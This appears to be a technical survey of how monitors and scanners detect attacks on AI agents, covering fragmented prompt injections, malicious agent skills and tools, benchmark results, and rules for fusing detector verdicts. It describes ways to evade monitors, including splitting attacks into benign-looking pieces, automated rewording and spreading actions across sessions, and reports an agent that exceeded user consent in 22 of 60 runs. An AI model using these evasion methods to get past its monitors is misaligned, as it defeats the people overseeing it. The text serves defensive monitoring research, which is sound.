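Hu and Wang found that letting a monitor read all the pieces, rather than a single view, was not enough to ensure that it blocked the attack. The next table shows how many of 50 locally benign attacks each monitor blocked, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5%.

| What the monitor used | Attacks blocked (of 50) |
|---|---|
| One piece at a time | 0 |
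| All pieces, as written | 0 |
| All pieces, after trying common decodings | 0 |
| All pieces, with a language model proposing reconstructions | 6 |
| AgentDojo's neural detector on the full text | 10 |
| All pieces, decoded with the encoding family known | 50 |

A monitor that flagged sessions at random would block two or three of the 50 at this FPR, so the language model's reconstructions did little better than guessing. The total variation bound for single pieces does not explain these failures, because the monitors received every piece, and anyone who knows the encoding can recover the program from the same text. The monitors lacked a representation of the evidence that makes the harm visible.

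A detector's view and its representation can therefore fail separately. If the detector reads only one piece, there may be no evidence in that piece to find, whatever method it uses. A detector that reads everything may still miss the evidence, but a better method might find it.

The language model's result suggests that the pieces contained some detectable sign of the attack. Before proposing reconstructions, the model flagged 76% of attacks and 34% of benign sessions as seeming to hide something. A 34% false alarm rate is far too high for most uses, but the model did much better than chance.

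The right representation also depends on the kind of harm. Hu and Wang built a monitor that looks for the structure of computer code in the combined text. They trained it only on benign traffic. On attacks whose pieces contained readable code, its average AUROC was 0.874, but it caught about a quarter of them at a false positive rate of 5%. When the benign traffic also contained code, its AUROC fell to 0.09, because real programs looked more like code than the scattered attack did. Its AUROC was 0.41 on a harmful instruction in plain English.

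Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found a similar effect with ordinary, readable text. They tested monitors on sessions in which an agent came across a prompt injection and either obeyed or ignored it. A monitor that read the whole conversation and rated the overall intent of the tasks had an AUROC of 0.52, because the injected instruction looked just as malicious when the agent ignored it. When the same model read the same conversation but rated the agent's latest action, its AUROC was 0.985. A monitor that rated the action but saw only the agent's current message reached 0.92, still far better than the monitor that read the whole conversation and rated overall intent.

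### When a whole session looks harmless

Even a monitor that reads and understands a whole session cannot detect some violations. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. The user lets it share their free times with other people, but not the reasons they are busy at other times.

Suppose the assistant runs twice with the same free slots. In one run, a busy slot is a confidential job interview, and in the other it is an ordinary meeting. If the assistant offers different times in the two runs, its offers depend on information it was not supposed to reveal. Yet every slot it offers is free, so neither run contains a mistake.

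Under the policy, any two runs with the same authorised information must disclose the same things. A single run can't break a rule about pairs, so a monitor that flags any single run raises a false alarm. A monitor that checks runs one at a time and raises no false alarms therefore detects none of these violations. Pandey and colleagues connect this to an older finding in computer security that parts can each satisfy a security property while the whole violates it.

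The researchers asked nine language models to check each action in such a pair of runs. The models approved nearly all the actions and blocked them about as often as they blocked a benign control. When given both runs together, the same models flagged the violation.

Unlike the total variation bound, this proof applies only to monitors that never raise a false alarm. A monitor could catch these violations by blocking every disclosure after the assistant has read the private reasons, but it would also block legitimate replies. Comparing runs also has limits, because language models behave partly at random. Two offers may differ by chance, so a monitor would need many runs to establish that the private reason caused the difference.

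Other violations fit within one session. Pandey and colleagues also tested a live agent, and in 22 of 60 runs it took actions that were each permitted but together exceeded what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether each action matched the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a guard that tracked how the actions combined prevented all of these violations.

### Splitting often leaves clues

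These limits matter less if attackers rarely manage to make every part look ordinary, and there is good evidence that many published attacks include parts that look suspicious. Pramod and colleagues also tested monitors on harmful tasks that earlier researchers had split into 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests. A language model played the agent, carried out the requests one by one and simulated the results of its tools.

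One monitor rated each of the agent's messages separately and raised an alarm if any score was high enough, so it worked as a union over parts. Another monitor read the whole conversation up to each message.

| Monitor | AUROC | Attacks caught at an FPR of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 0.90 | 78% |
| Whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% |

The single-message monitor did well because many of the parts were not harmless. In one task, the agent wrote an email to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords, sent it, and saved the passwords that came back. A monitor can recognise stolen passwords without seeing the rest of the conversation, so an attack like this is not locally benign even though it is split into parts.

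The wider view still cut the share of missed attacks from 22% to 4%, and it had the higher AUROC for all nine models on which Pramod and colleagues compared the two. But at an FPR of 10%, less than 1% of either monitor's alarms would be real if one session in 1,000 were an attack. The researchers had to accept such a high rate because few of their monitors could operate at a lower one. At an FPR of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold.

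Composition is only one reason detectors miss attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) sorted the errors of a guard that inspects each tool call before it runs. Risk that built up over several steps was the main cause of 17.5% of the guard's misses, while the most common cause, at 19.8%, was failure to recognise malicious intent. Of its false alarms, 43.6% were triggered by benign uses of sensitive tools, the same kind of error as flagging every read of a secret.

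Local detectors can also score well by using clues unrelated to the attack. On R-Judge, an agent safety benchmark, Hu and Wang built a classifier that used only the length of each session. Its AUROC was 0.94, but it fell to chance when they matched the lengths of attack and benign sessions.

An attacker who looks for the clues an attack leaves may be able to remove them. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) split reconstructed cyberattacks into separate requests and found that a safety model judging one request at a time let through about 60% of them as first written, and nearly all after automated rewording. This difference matters more for detecting whole attacks than the percentages suggest, because the attacks averaged about ten requests. If the verdicts were independent, a model that passed 60% of requests would still flag at least one in over 99% of attacks.

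Detectors that linked events across sessions still reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96 on these attacks. The test data may account for some of that performance, because Mehta and colleagues recorded the attack sessions from real runs in a test environment but had a language model write the benign ones.

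## What happened when existing detectors were combined against such attacks?

Guo and colleagues tested unions of detectors on MalSkillBench, their benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources, took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and generated the other 3,214 with a language model altered not to refuse.

### Building the benchmark

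Each generated skill copies the name, description and layout of a real one. The malicious part is code in 1,346 of them and an instruction to the agent in 1,300. Another 568 are mixed attacks, which need both. In one kind of mixed attack, the agent follows instructions to download a file, which a script then runs. In another, the agent writes a configuration file that the script loads.

To check that the attacks worked, the researchers ran each generated skill in an isolated container and gave a coding agent an ordinary request matching the skill's advertised purpose. They kept a skill if the recorded activity showed an expected sign of the attack, such as a connection to a particular server, or if a language model judged with at least 70% confidence that the attack had occurred. Code and mixed attacks usually left several clear traces. Attacks made only of instructions left none in the system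 calls, so their labels rest mostly on the language model's judgement. A skill also counted as malicious if the agent noticed the planted instruction and refused it. Two researchers checked a sample of 300 skills and agreed with every label.

The benign skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and had passed its security screening. They did not go through the same runtime test, so a few could be malicious.

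The skills collected from public sources are much less varied than their number suggests. Two accounts uploaded 81% of them, and 86% contain instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates, which left only 193 of the 703 skills, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. This lack of variety can make a detector look better than it is. VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus scanners, caught 88% of the collected skills but only 22% of all the malicious skills in the benchmark.

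### Code scanners and prompt-injection defences

Guo and colleagues used five existing scanners for malicious software packages and six existing defences against prompt injection. The package scanners look for dangerous functions, suspicious dependencies and known code patterns. The prompt-injection defences look for text intended to take control of a model.

| Tool | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged (of 4,000) | False positive rate |
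|---|---|---|---|
| **Package scanners** | | | |
| Bandit4Mal | 36.2% | 242 | 6.1% |
| GuardDog | 15.4% | 49 | 1.2% |
| OSSGadget | 97.3% | 3,587 | 89.7% |
| MalGuard | 15.1% | 4 | 0.1% |
| SAP | 99.5% | 3,858 | 96.5% |
| **Prompt-injection defences** | | | |
| DataSentinel | 99.7% | 3,979 | 99.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.9% | 6 | 0.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 96.0% | 3,478 | 87.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26.2% | 1,255 | 31.4% |
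| MELON | 14.4% | 59 | 1.5% |
| Attention Tracker | 100.0% | 4,000 | 100.0% |

Five of the tools flagged nearly everything, and the other six missed most attacks. Attention Tracker flagged all 7,944 skills, so its verdict can't distinguish malicious skills from benign ones. Prompt Guard 2 did worse than guessing because it flagged benign skills more often than malicious ones.

Guo and colleagues explain these results by saying that each family reads only one half of a skill. That is true of what the tools were built to detect, but not of their input. The researchers joined each skill's instructions and scripts into a single text and gave all of it to the prompt-injection defences. Those defences therefore received the evidence but could not recognise it, so the total variation bound on single parts does not explain their failures.

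### OR and AND

The researchers then paired each package scanner with each prompt-injection defence. The union of SAP and DataSentinel flagged every malicious skill and nearly every benign one. The union of OSSGadget and NeMo Guardrails flagged 99.2% of malicious skills and 96.4% of benign ones, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. The difference was 7.6 points for OSSGadget alone and 9.0 for NeMo Guardrails alone, so by this measure the union separated malicious skills from benign ones less well than either detector did on its own.

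With AND, some pairs, such as MalGuard with Llama Guard 3, raised no false alarms but caught 5% of attacks or fewer. According to the paper's summary, AND cuts recall below 6%, but this is true only of pairs like these. OSSGadget or SAP combined with NeMo Guardrails kept a recall of 94% to 96%, with an FPR of 80% to 84%. Attention Tracker flags every input, so adding it to Bandit4Mal with AND changes nothing, and the pair still catches 36.2% of attacks. AND can catch no more attacks than its weakest detector catches alone, as in Gosmar and Dahl's comparison of voting rules.

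Combining the tools that rarely flag anything would raise few false alarms but miss most attacks. MalGuard and Llama Guard 3 flagged 4 and 6 benign skills, so their union can have at most 10 false alarms in 4,000. But it can catch at most 28% of the malicious skills, even if the two tools never catch the same one. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of attacks from sources that the benchmark's developers had held back, and SkillSpector caught none, so their union would also catch 2.5%.

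Guo and colleagues also tried using the borrowed tools to adjust the verdicts of a strong skill scanner. They took either the full version of Sentry's scanner, which uses a language model, or AI-Infra-Guard, and added one package scanner and one prompt-injection defence. For each rule, they reported the pair that worked best:

- When any of the three could raise an alarm, the F1 score of Sentry's scanner went from 88.6% to 88.5%.
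- When at least one borrowed tool had to confirm each alarm, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 rose from 85.6% to 85.9%.
- When all three had to agree, the FPR fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, and recall fell to about 36%.

They conclude that no rule found a better balance than the skill scanner alone. That conclusion depends on a dataset in which half the skills are malicious. If only one skill in 1,000 were malicious, the precision of Sentry's scanner would be about 0.4%, while requiring all three tools to agree would give between 2% and 3%. The stricter rule would then be the better choice if a missed attack were less than about 350 times as bad as a false alarm. (Its recall is almost the same as Bandit4Mal's, so the best pair was probably Bandit4Mal and a defence that flags nearly everything.)

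### Did the unions miss mixed attacks?

Guo and colleagues do not report how many mixed attacks any pair of existing detectors caught, and the number can't be worked out from the overall totals. MalGuard caught 595 malicious skills and Llama Guard 3 caught 508. Together, those detections could include all 568 mixed attacks or none of them. The argument that no combination of verdicts can recover the relationship between code and instructions may be right, but the experiment does not test it.

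The benchmark does report recall on mixed attacks for scanners built for skills.

| Scanner | Code attacks caught | Instruction attacks caught | Mixed attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 36.6% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 9.6% |

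Mixed attacks were among the easiest to catch because, as Guo and colleagues point out, they eventually expose executable code or a chain of downloads. Scanners most often missed attacks that consisted only of instructions, where all the evidence was in one half of the skill.

These figures also imply that, on this benchmark, a union of Cisco's rules and Llama Guard 3 would catch at least 72% of mixed attacks at an FPR of at most 9.8%. If one skill in 1,000 were malicious, however, less than 1% of the union's alarms would be real. According to Yang and colleagues, the Cisco rules include a check for suspicious combinations of behaviour across files, so this is not a pure union of local detectors.

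Yang and colleagues examined why skill scanners fail and found causes unrelated to composition. Sometimes a scanner recognised a malicious instruction but rated it too mild to block, or a later review stage dismissed a correct finding. Scanners often raised false alarms over sensitive operations, such as reading a password, that served the skill's legitimate purpose. The best detector in their tests, skill-vetter, has an AI agent read every file and judge whether the requested permissions fit the skill's stated purpose. It missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones, on a different mix of data.

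### Three scanners on a public marketplace

ClawHub runs several scanners on the skills it lists, so its records show how many skills a union would flag in practice. In *After the Party* (2026), 61,990 listings had verdicts from all three scanners studied. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them (39%), and all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) similarly found that 82% of flagged skills were flagged by exactly one scanner.

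Nobody has checked all these listings by hand, so the union's FPR is unknown, but it is probably high. An earlier review by the security company Snyk, which Guo and colleagues cite, confirmed malicious content in 76 of 3,984 skills, or about 2%. Some of the flags may be warnings about risky features, but a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would still lose more than a third of its listings.

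### Six scanners on malicious tools

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a plain union of detectors, which they call the Combined Scanner, on tools for AI agents. They used language models to write 1,300 malicious tools covering 13 kinds of harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files. They also inserted the malicious code into 5,727 real tools to make Trojans that do both their advertised job and the harmful one. The benign set had 4,846 other real tools from 1,147 code repositories.

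The union consists of six detectors, and the table shows three of them. The figures combine the published results for every kind of harm and every category of benign tool.

| Detector | Standalone malicious tools caught | Trojans caught | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Union of all six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

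The union of detectors flagged about two thirds of the benign repositories, with rates from 51% to 82% depending on the category. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged benign tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

Most of the union's false alarms came from Bandit, which looks for insecure code patterns. Adding the other five scanners raised the FPR only about 3 percentage points above Bandit's own, although two of them each flagged more than a third of benign repositories. If the six had raised false alarms independently, the union would have flagged about 88% of benign repositories. Unlike the text detectors in the web-agent test, these scanners tended to flag the same ones.

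The Combined Scanner had the highest accuracy in the study, at 81.4%, but the test contained 7,027 malicious tools and only 1,147 benign repositories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 86%. If one tool in 1,000 were a Trojan and the error rates stayed the same, about 6% of the Cisco scanner's alarms would be real, compared with 0.14% of the Combined Scanner's.

Hu and colleagues treated VirusTotal as a union, counting a tool as flagged if any of VirusTotal's antivirus scanners flagged it. It raised no false alarms but caught almost none of the malicious tools, so a union can miss attacks even when it raises no false alarms. These results are not evidence about compositional attacks, though, because each malicious tool contains all its harmful code in one place.

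### Plans made of routine steps

In many systems, a language model called an orchestrator divides a request into steps and assigns them to other AI agents. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026), Ahad, Hossain and colleagues studied requests that lead an orchestrator to write a harmful plan whose steps each look routine. One request was to show live customer account figures on board members' personal devices. The orchestrator's plan extracts the records, reformats them and publishes them to an outside service, which breaks a company rule requiring a data protection agreement for such sharing.

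The researchers tried 14 such requests, and 10 (71%) produced plans that they counted as successful attacks. They report that every step passed six families of safety classifier and that a plan-level defence caught all 10 attacks with no false alarms.

The detailed results do not support the claim about the six families. Four of the six flagged nothing. WildGuard flagged 16 of the 42 steps in the attack plans (38%) and 7 of the 24 steps in the benign plans (29%). PromptGuard, which read whole plans, flagged 11 of the 14 attack plans and all 8 benign ones. A union of all six would have caught at least 11 of the 14 attack plans, but it would also have flagged every benign plan.

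The perfect detection rate follows from the definition of an attack. The defence combines a language model that checks the complete plan for a violated policy clause with fixed rules that track data between steps. A plan counted as an attack only if the language model flagged it, so that model could not miss one. In the other four cases, a separate judge rated the plan a violation but the language model was uncertain, and the study counts these as failed attacks rather than missed ones. The fixed rules' results are better evidence because the definition does not depend on those rules. They flagged nine of the ten attacks and none of the benign plans.

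Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no better classifier of single steps could close the gap. It uses a fragmentation score, which is 1 minus the highest score that any classifier gives to any step:

FS(P) = 1 − maxᵢ max_c f_c(Tᵢ)

Here P is the plan, Tᵢ is a step and f_c(Tᵢ) is classifier c's score for that step. If a classifier blocks any step that scores at least τ, the plan evades every classifier exactly when FS(P) > 1 − τ. This condition is correct, but it only restates that every step scores below τ on every classifier.

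The claim about better classifiers assumes that a step is safe because the existing classifiers scored it zero, but a better classifier might score it higher. When a language model rated the steps separately, 12 of the 14 plans had at least one step that scored 4 out of 5, the score that counted as a violation for a whole plan. In another test, a language model found a violation within a single step in all 14 plans. The researchers say that none of the cases is purely compositional.

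The false positive rate depends on the benign plans, so the 14 attack requests don't help estimate it. The researchers wrote ten benign requests, but two failed to produce a plan. None of the remaining eight plans raised a false alarm, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 37% for the false positive rate. It would take about 300 benign plans without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. The estimate that 71% of attack requests succeed is also imprecise, with an interval from 42% to 92%. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* describes the study as a pilot.

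### Skills that are harmful only together

An attacker can also spread an attack across several skills. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three skills that review a patient's prescriptions. One plays down drugs that the patient recently stopped taking, another lowers the severity rating of any interaction with those drugs, and the third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. Each change has a plausible reason, but together they can hide a dangerous interaction from the doctor.

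The researchers used AI agents to modify real skills from ClawHub in this way and collected 213 working attacks, averaging 3.25 skills each. The attacks succeeded 89% of the time on average across three agent systems and eight language models. When the researchers restored the original version of one skill in a set of three, success fell to between 13% and 18%, so most of the harm depended on the combination.

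They ran scanners on the modified skills and on the originals, which makes it possible to separate detections from ordinary false alarms.

| Scanner | Original flagged | Modified flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **One skill at a time** | | |
| Skill-Scanner, rules | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| Skill-Scanner, language model | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| Skill-Vetter | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| AIG-Scanner | 7.0% | 10.8% |
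| **All skills in a set together** | | |
| Skill-Scanner, rules | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| SkillProbe | 14.0% | 18.3% |
| Language model given all the skills | 11.8% | 17.0% |

Every scanner that read one skill at a time flagged modified skills slightly more often than originals, so the changes were faintly detectable. A union, which flags a set if any of its skills is flagged, would pick up some of this signal. If the verdicts were independent, Skill-Scanner with a language model would flag about 37% of modified sets and 26% of original ones. This is better than guessing, but far too unreliable to act on.

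While building the benchmark, the researchers kept only attacks whose skills each passed a security scanner, which partly explains the low detection rates. The scanners that read whole sets did little better, so access to all the parts was not enough, as in Hu and Wang's experiment. Four defences that watch the agent while it works also missed between 82.5% and 91.8% of the attacks, and the best was one that examines the whole run.

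Zhu and colleagues then built a scanner specifically for these attacks. A language model first summarises what each skill does and under what conditions. It then works out what the skills would do in sequence and looks for a result that none would produce alone. Finally, it describes a situation that would trigger this sequence and judges whether the outcome would be unsafe.

This scanner cut the share of attacks that escaped detection by more than 30 percentage points when each skill built on the previous one's output, as in the prescription example. It helped less when the skills contributed separate pieces to the final result, and least when an attack mixed the two patterns. The researchers call it a proof of concept and do not give its false alarm rate. That rate could be substantial, because a model asked to imagine how a set of skills might cause harm may also come up with an explanation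 for harmless sets. Even the simpler scanner that read all the skills together flagged 11.8% of the originals.

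## How does fusing evidence differ from combining verdicts?

Fusion works from the evidence or scores behind the detectors' verdicts, so it can use information that unions and votes never receive.

### What a verdict leaves out

A verdict records only which side of a threshold a score fell on. Likelihood ratios show how much information this loses. An observation's likelihood ratio is the probability that an attack produces it divided by the probability that a benign item does, so a ratio above 1 is evidence of an attack and a ratio below 1 is evidence against one. The table gives the ratios for the invented detector introduced earlier, which catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of 2% when its threshold is 0.5.

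| Score | Share of attacks | Share of benign items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 60% | 0.2% | 300 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30% | 1.8% | 17 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 8% | 18% | 0.44 |
| Below 0.2 | 2% | 80% | 0.025 |

At that threshold, a malicious verdict has a likelihood ratio of 45 and a benign verdict 0.10. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 produce the same verdict and so get the same weight, although 0.9 is very strong evidence and 0.6 is much weaker.

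Suppose two such detectors examine each item and make independent errors, so their ratios multiply. If the first detector scores an item 0.9 and the second scores it 0.4, the combined ratio is 133. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.1, the combined ratio is 0.42, which slightly favours a benign item. The first detector's verdict is malicious and the second's is benign for both items, so a rule that uses only verdicts must treat them alike.

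Engineers who design sensor networks have long studied this loss, because a sensor that reports a single bit uses less power and bandwidth than one that reports its measurements. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fusion of raw data, of features computed from the data, and of decisions. Its "decision fusion" includes unions, votes and other ways of combining verdicts. Sensors can also report a score, or a score rounded to a few bands like those in the table.

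The next table shows what each level preserves when an agent reads a secret and sends data out.

| Level | What the detectors pass on | What the combining rule cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The file read, the data sent, the address, the times | Anything that nobody extracted |
| Scores | 0.6 for the read, 0.7 for the send | Whether the data came from the file |
| Verdicts | Malicious, malicious | Also how suspicious each act was |

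Fusing scores preserves how suspicious each act looked, but not how the acts are related. Suppose one agent reads a password and sends it out, while another reads a password and then sends out a weather report. The two sessions may have the same pair of scores. To tell them apart, a detector needs the contents of both acts or a feature computed from them, such as whether the outgoing data contains the password.

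Combining verdicts still has practical advantages. A team can replace one detector without rebuilding the others, and some detectors, such as PromptArmor, output only a verdict.

### The best rule for a given false positive rate

Let y stand for everything the combining rule receives, whether verdicts, scores or features. Its likelihood ratio is:

ℓ(y) = P(y | attack) / P(y | benign)

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a result that applies to any such y. For a fixed FPR, no rule has a higher TPR than one that flags every observation whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold τ. (If flagging all the observations with a ratio of exactly τ would exceed the permitted FPR, the rule flags a random share of them.)

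Flagging an observation y adds P(y | benign) to the FPR and P(y | attack) to the TPR. The likelihood ratio, P(y | attack) / P(y | benign), is therefore the TPR gained per unit of FPR. For a given limit on the FPR, a rule catches the most attacks if it flags observations in descending order of this ratio until it reaches the limit.

Applied to a single observation, the earlier cost condition for adding a detector sets the threshold. A team should flag y if:

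ℓ(y) > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The Neyman–Pearson rule makes the best use of y, but it can't recover evidence that y lacks. It gives the best rule for combining verdicts, but applying it to the underlying evidence does at least as well when the probabilities are known, because a rule can always ignore the extra evidence. When the probabilities are estimated, the extra evidence can make the rule worse.

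*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, 2007) applies this to verdicts. Five detectors can produce 32 combinations of verdicts, and there are more than four billion ways to choose which combinations should raise an alarm. But a team only needs to sort the 32 combinations by likelihood ratio and decide how far down the list to raise alarms. That leaves 33 rules to consider, including those that flag everything or nothing.

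The method does not assume that the detectors are independent, and it can produce surprising rules. Barreno and colleagues constructed this example with two detectors:

| Verdicts | Share of attacks | Share of benign items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both malicious | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Both benign | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Only the second malicious | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Only the first malicious | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

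The first detector catches 60% of attacks at an FPR of 40%, and the second catches 70% at 60%, so both are better than guessing. Their union catches 80% at an FPR of 90%, which is worse than guessing. Flagging an item when the two verdicts agree, whether both detectors raise an alarm or neither does, catches 70% at an FPR of 20%. No weighted vote of the two detectors can express that rule.

This pattern could occur if ordinary items usually set off exactly one of the two detectors. A team would not discover it by testing each detector separately.

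### Weighing verdicts

If the detectors' errors are independent, the likelihood ratio of a combination is the product of the ratios of its verdicts, and the team needs only each detector's TPR and FPR. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the resulting rule. It takes logarithms, so that the ratios add, and computes:

total = Σ log(TPRᵢ / FPRᵢ) over the detectors that fire + Σ log((1 − TPRᵢ) / (1 − FPRᵢ)) over the detectors that stay silent

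The rule raises an alarm if the total exceeds log τ. An alarm from a detector with few false alarms adds a lot, and silence from a detector with few misses subtracts a lot.

If all the detectors have the same error rates, only the number that fire matters. Suppose three independent detectors each catch 80% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, and one item in 1,000 is an attack.

| Detectors that fire | Likelihood ratio | An alarm is worthwhile if a miss is at least this many times as bad as a false alarm |
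|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 121,000 |
| One | 3.3 | 306 |
| Two | 1,300 | 0.8 |
| Three | 512,000 | 0.002 |

A union is the best rule if a miss is between 306 and 121,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, flagging everything is best. A majority vote is best between 0.8 and 306, and an intersection is best below 0.8. If only one item in 100,000 were an attack, a union would be best only when a miss was more than about 30,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

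Barreno and colleagues proved that when detectors are independent and all better than guessing, OR and AND are always among the optimal rules, even if the detectors' error rates differ. Each rule is therefore best at some false positive rate, but a team might not accept that rate.

Likelihood ratios also explain why majority voting did badly in Gosmar and Dahl's experiment, where one detector was much stronger than the others. Suppose a strong detector catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, and two weak ones each catch 30% at an FPR of 5%. The likelihood ratio is 489 if only the strong detector fires and 3.6 if only the two weak ones fire. A majority vote raises an alarm only in the second case, even though the evidence of an attack is much stronger in the first.

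*Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015) also applies Chair and Varshney's rule to phones, checking who the user is by writing style, choice of apps, browsing and location. For each kind of evidence, the system combines the scores into one verdict. It then uses the rule to weigh the four verdicts. The error rates required by the rule are easier to estimate for phones than for most attacks, because another user's behaviour can stand in for an intruder's.

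### Tests on real detectors

Barreno and colleagues tested their method with five standard classifiers on four public datasets, one about income and three about thyroid disease. They counted how often each combination of verdicts occurred in the training data, ranked the combinations by likelihood ratio, and applied the resulting rules to new data. On every dataset, the combined ROC curve was above the curves of all five classifiers. None of the data concerned security, and the rarest outcome was presumably far more common than most attacks.

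*Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Gu, Cárdenas and Lee, 2008) applies the same idea to intrusion alarms. Its example against OR is an input-length check, which may often fire on harmless requests, and its example against AND is a worm signature that requires several pieces of text to appear together, so it misses any copy of the worm that lacks one.

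They recorded 30 minutes of web traffic at Georgia Tech, about five million packets, and used one half for training and the other for testing. They then added attacks generated with hacking tools to the test half, at a base rate of about one in 1,200. The three detectors were Snort, which searches for known attacks, and two anomaly detectors, PAYL and NetAD, which look for unusual patterns of bytes.

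An alarm from PAYL alone was stronger evidence than a joint alarm from Snort and NetAD. A majority vote would have kept the joint alarm and discarded PAYL's, while a union would have raised the same alarm for both. Gu and colleagues report that ranking combinations by likelihood ratio outperformed AND, OR, majority voting and weighted voting across several datasets.

The three detectors may rank differently at another site or against other attacks, because the ratios come from one short recording and one set of tools.

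### When pieces of evidence depend on each other

The earlier example of an agent that reads secrets and sends data out has 10,000 benign sessions and 10 attacks. A read occurs in every attack and in 10.1% of benign sessions, so its likelihood ratio is about 9.9. A send has the same ratio.

If the two acts were independent, their joint ratio would be 9.9 × 9.9, or about 98. The true ratio is 1,000, because the acts occur together in every attack but in only 0.1% of benign sessions. Ordinary tasks in this example seldom need both acts, so the combination is about ten times rarer in benign sessions than independence would predict.

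Dependence can also weaken the evidence. Suppose another company runs a backup job that logs in with a stored password and copies files to an outside server. Its benign sessions contain as many reads and sends as the first company's, but the reads and sends nearly always occur together.

| | Separate tasks | Backup job |
|---|---|---|
| Benign sessions with only a read | 1,000 | 10 |
| Benign sessions with only a send | 1,000 | 10 |
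| Benign sessions with both | 10 | 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of a read | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Likelihood ratio of a send | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Joint ratio, assuming independence | 98 | 98 |
| True joint ratio | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of an attack, assuming independence | 9% | 9% |
| True chance of an attack | 50% | 1% |

The two companies look identical to anyone who measures reads and sends separately. The correct calculation weighs the second act in light of the first:

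ℓ(read, send) = ℓ(read) × P(send | read, attack) / P(send | read, benign)

At the first company, about 1% of benign sessions with a read also contain a send, so the send multiplies the ratio by 101. At the second, 99% do, so the send barely changes the ratio.

In both companies, sessions with both acts still rank as the most suspicious if the team assumes independence. But the assumption can lead the team to the wrong decision about whether to respond. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the first company should investigate these sessions, but it would ignore them if it assumed independence. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the second company should ignore them, but under the same assumption it would investigate all 1,010, of which 10 are attacks.

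The second company could do better by adding evidence that explains the dependence. If its logs identify the backup job, a detector can check whether the job copied its usual files to its usual server. Without that check, an attacker who took over the job could hide among its ordinary sessions.

Similar corrections exist for verdicts. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule with terms for the correlations between detectors, including correlations among three or more. When all the correlations are zero, the extended rule reduces to the original. But a team with five detectors would have to estimate 26 correlations for attacks and another 26 for benign items.

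Dependence between observations also affects how each detector should work. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, explain that when observations are independent, each detector should apply a threshold to the likelihood ratio of its own evidence. When observations are dependent, this rule is no longer optimal in general, and finding the best set of detectors is usually intractable. In the example, how suspicious a read is depends on whether a send follows, so a detector that examines only one act has no correct threshold.

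### Linking evidence that belongs together

Before a detector can treat a read and a send as combined evidence, it has to establish that the two are connected. If it accepted any read and any send among ten separate sessions on the same computer, 42% of benign groups of ten would contain both, assuming the first company's rates and independent sessions. The likelihood ratio would fall from 1,000 to about 2.4. Nearly every group of 100 sessions would contain both, so the combination would provide almost no evidence of an attack.

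Stricter links make the combination more informative. The following table shows an invented breakdown of the first company's ten benign sessions, with all ten attacks assumed to meet every condition.

| Condition added | Benign sessions left | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both acts occur in the same session | 10 | 1,000 | 50% |
| The read comes first | 6 | 1,700 | 63% |
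| The outgoing data contains the secret | 4 | 2,500 | 71% |
| The user did not authorise the transfer | 1 | 10,000 | 91% |

Attackers can break each of these links. For example, they can read the secret in one session and send it in another, so a detector may need to follow the same account, file or agent across sessions. Some of the detectors in Mehta and colleagues' tests did this. A wider search finds more coincidences, so the detector needs stronger evidence that the acts are related.

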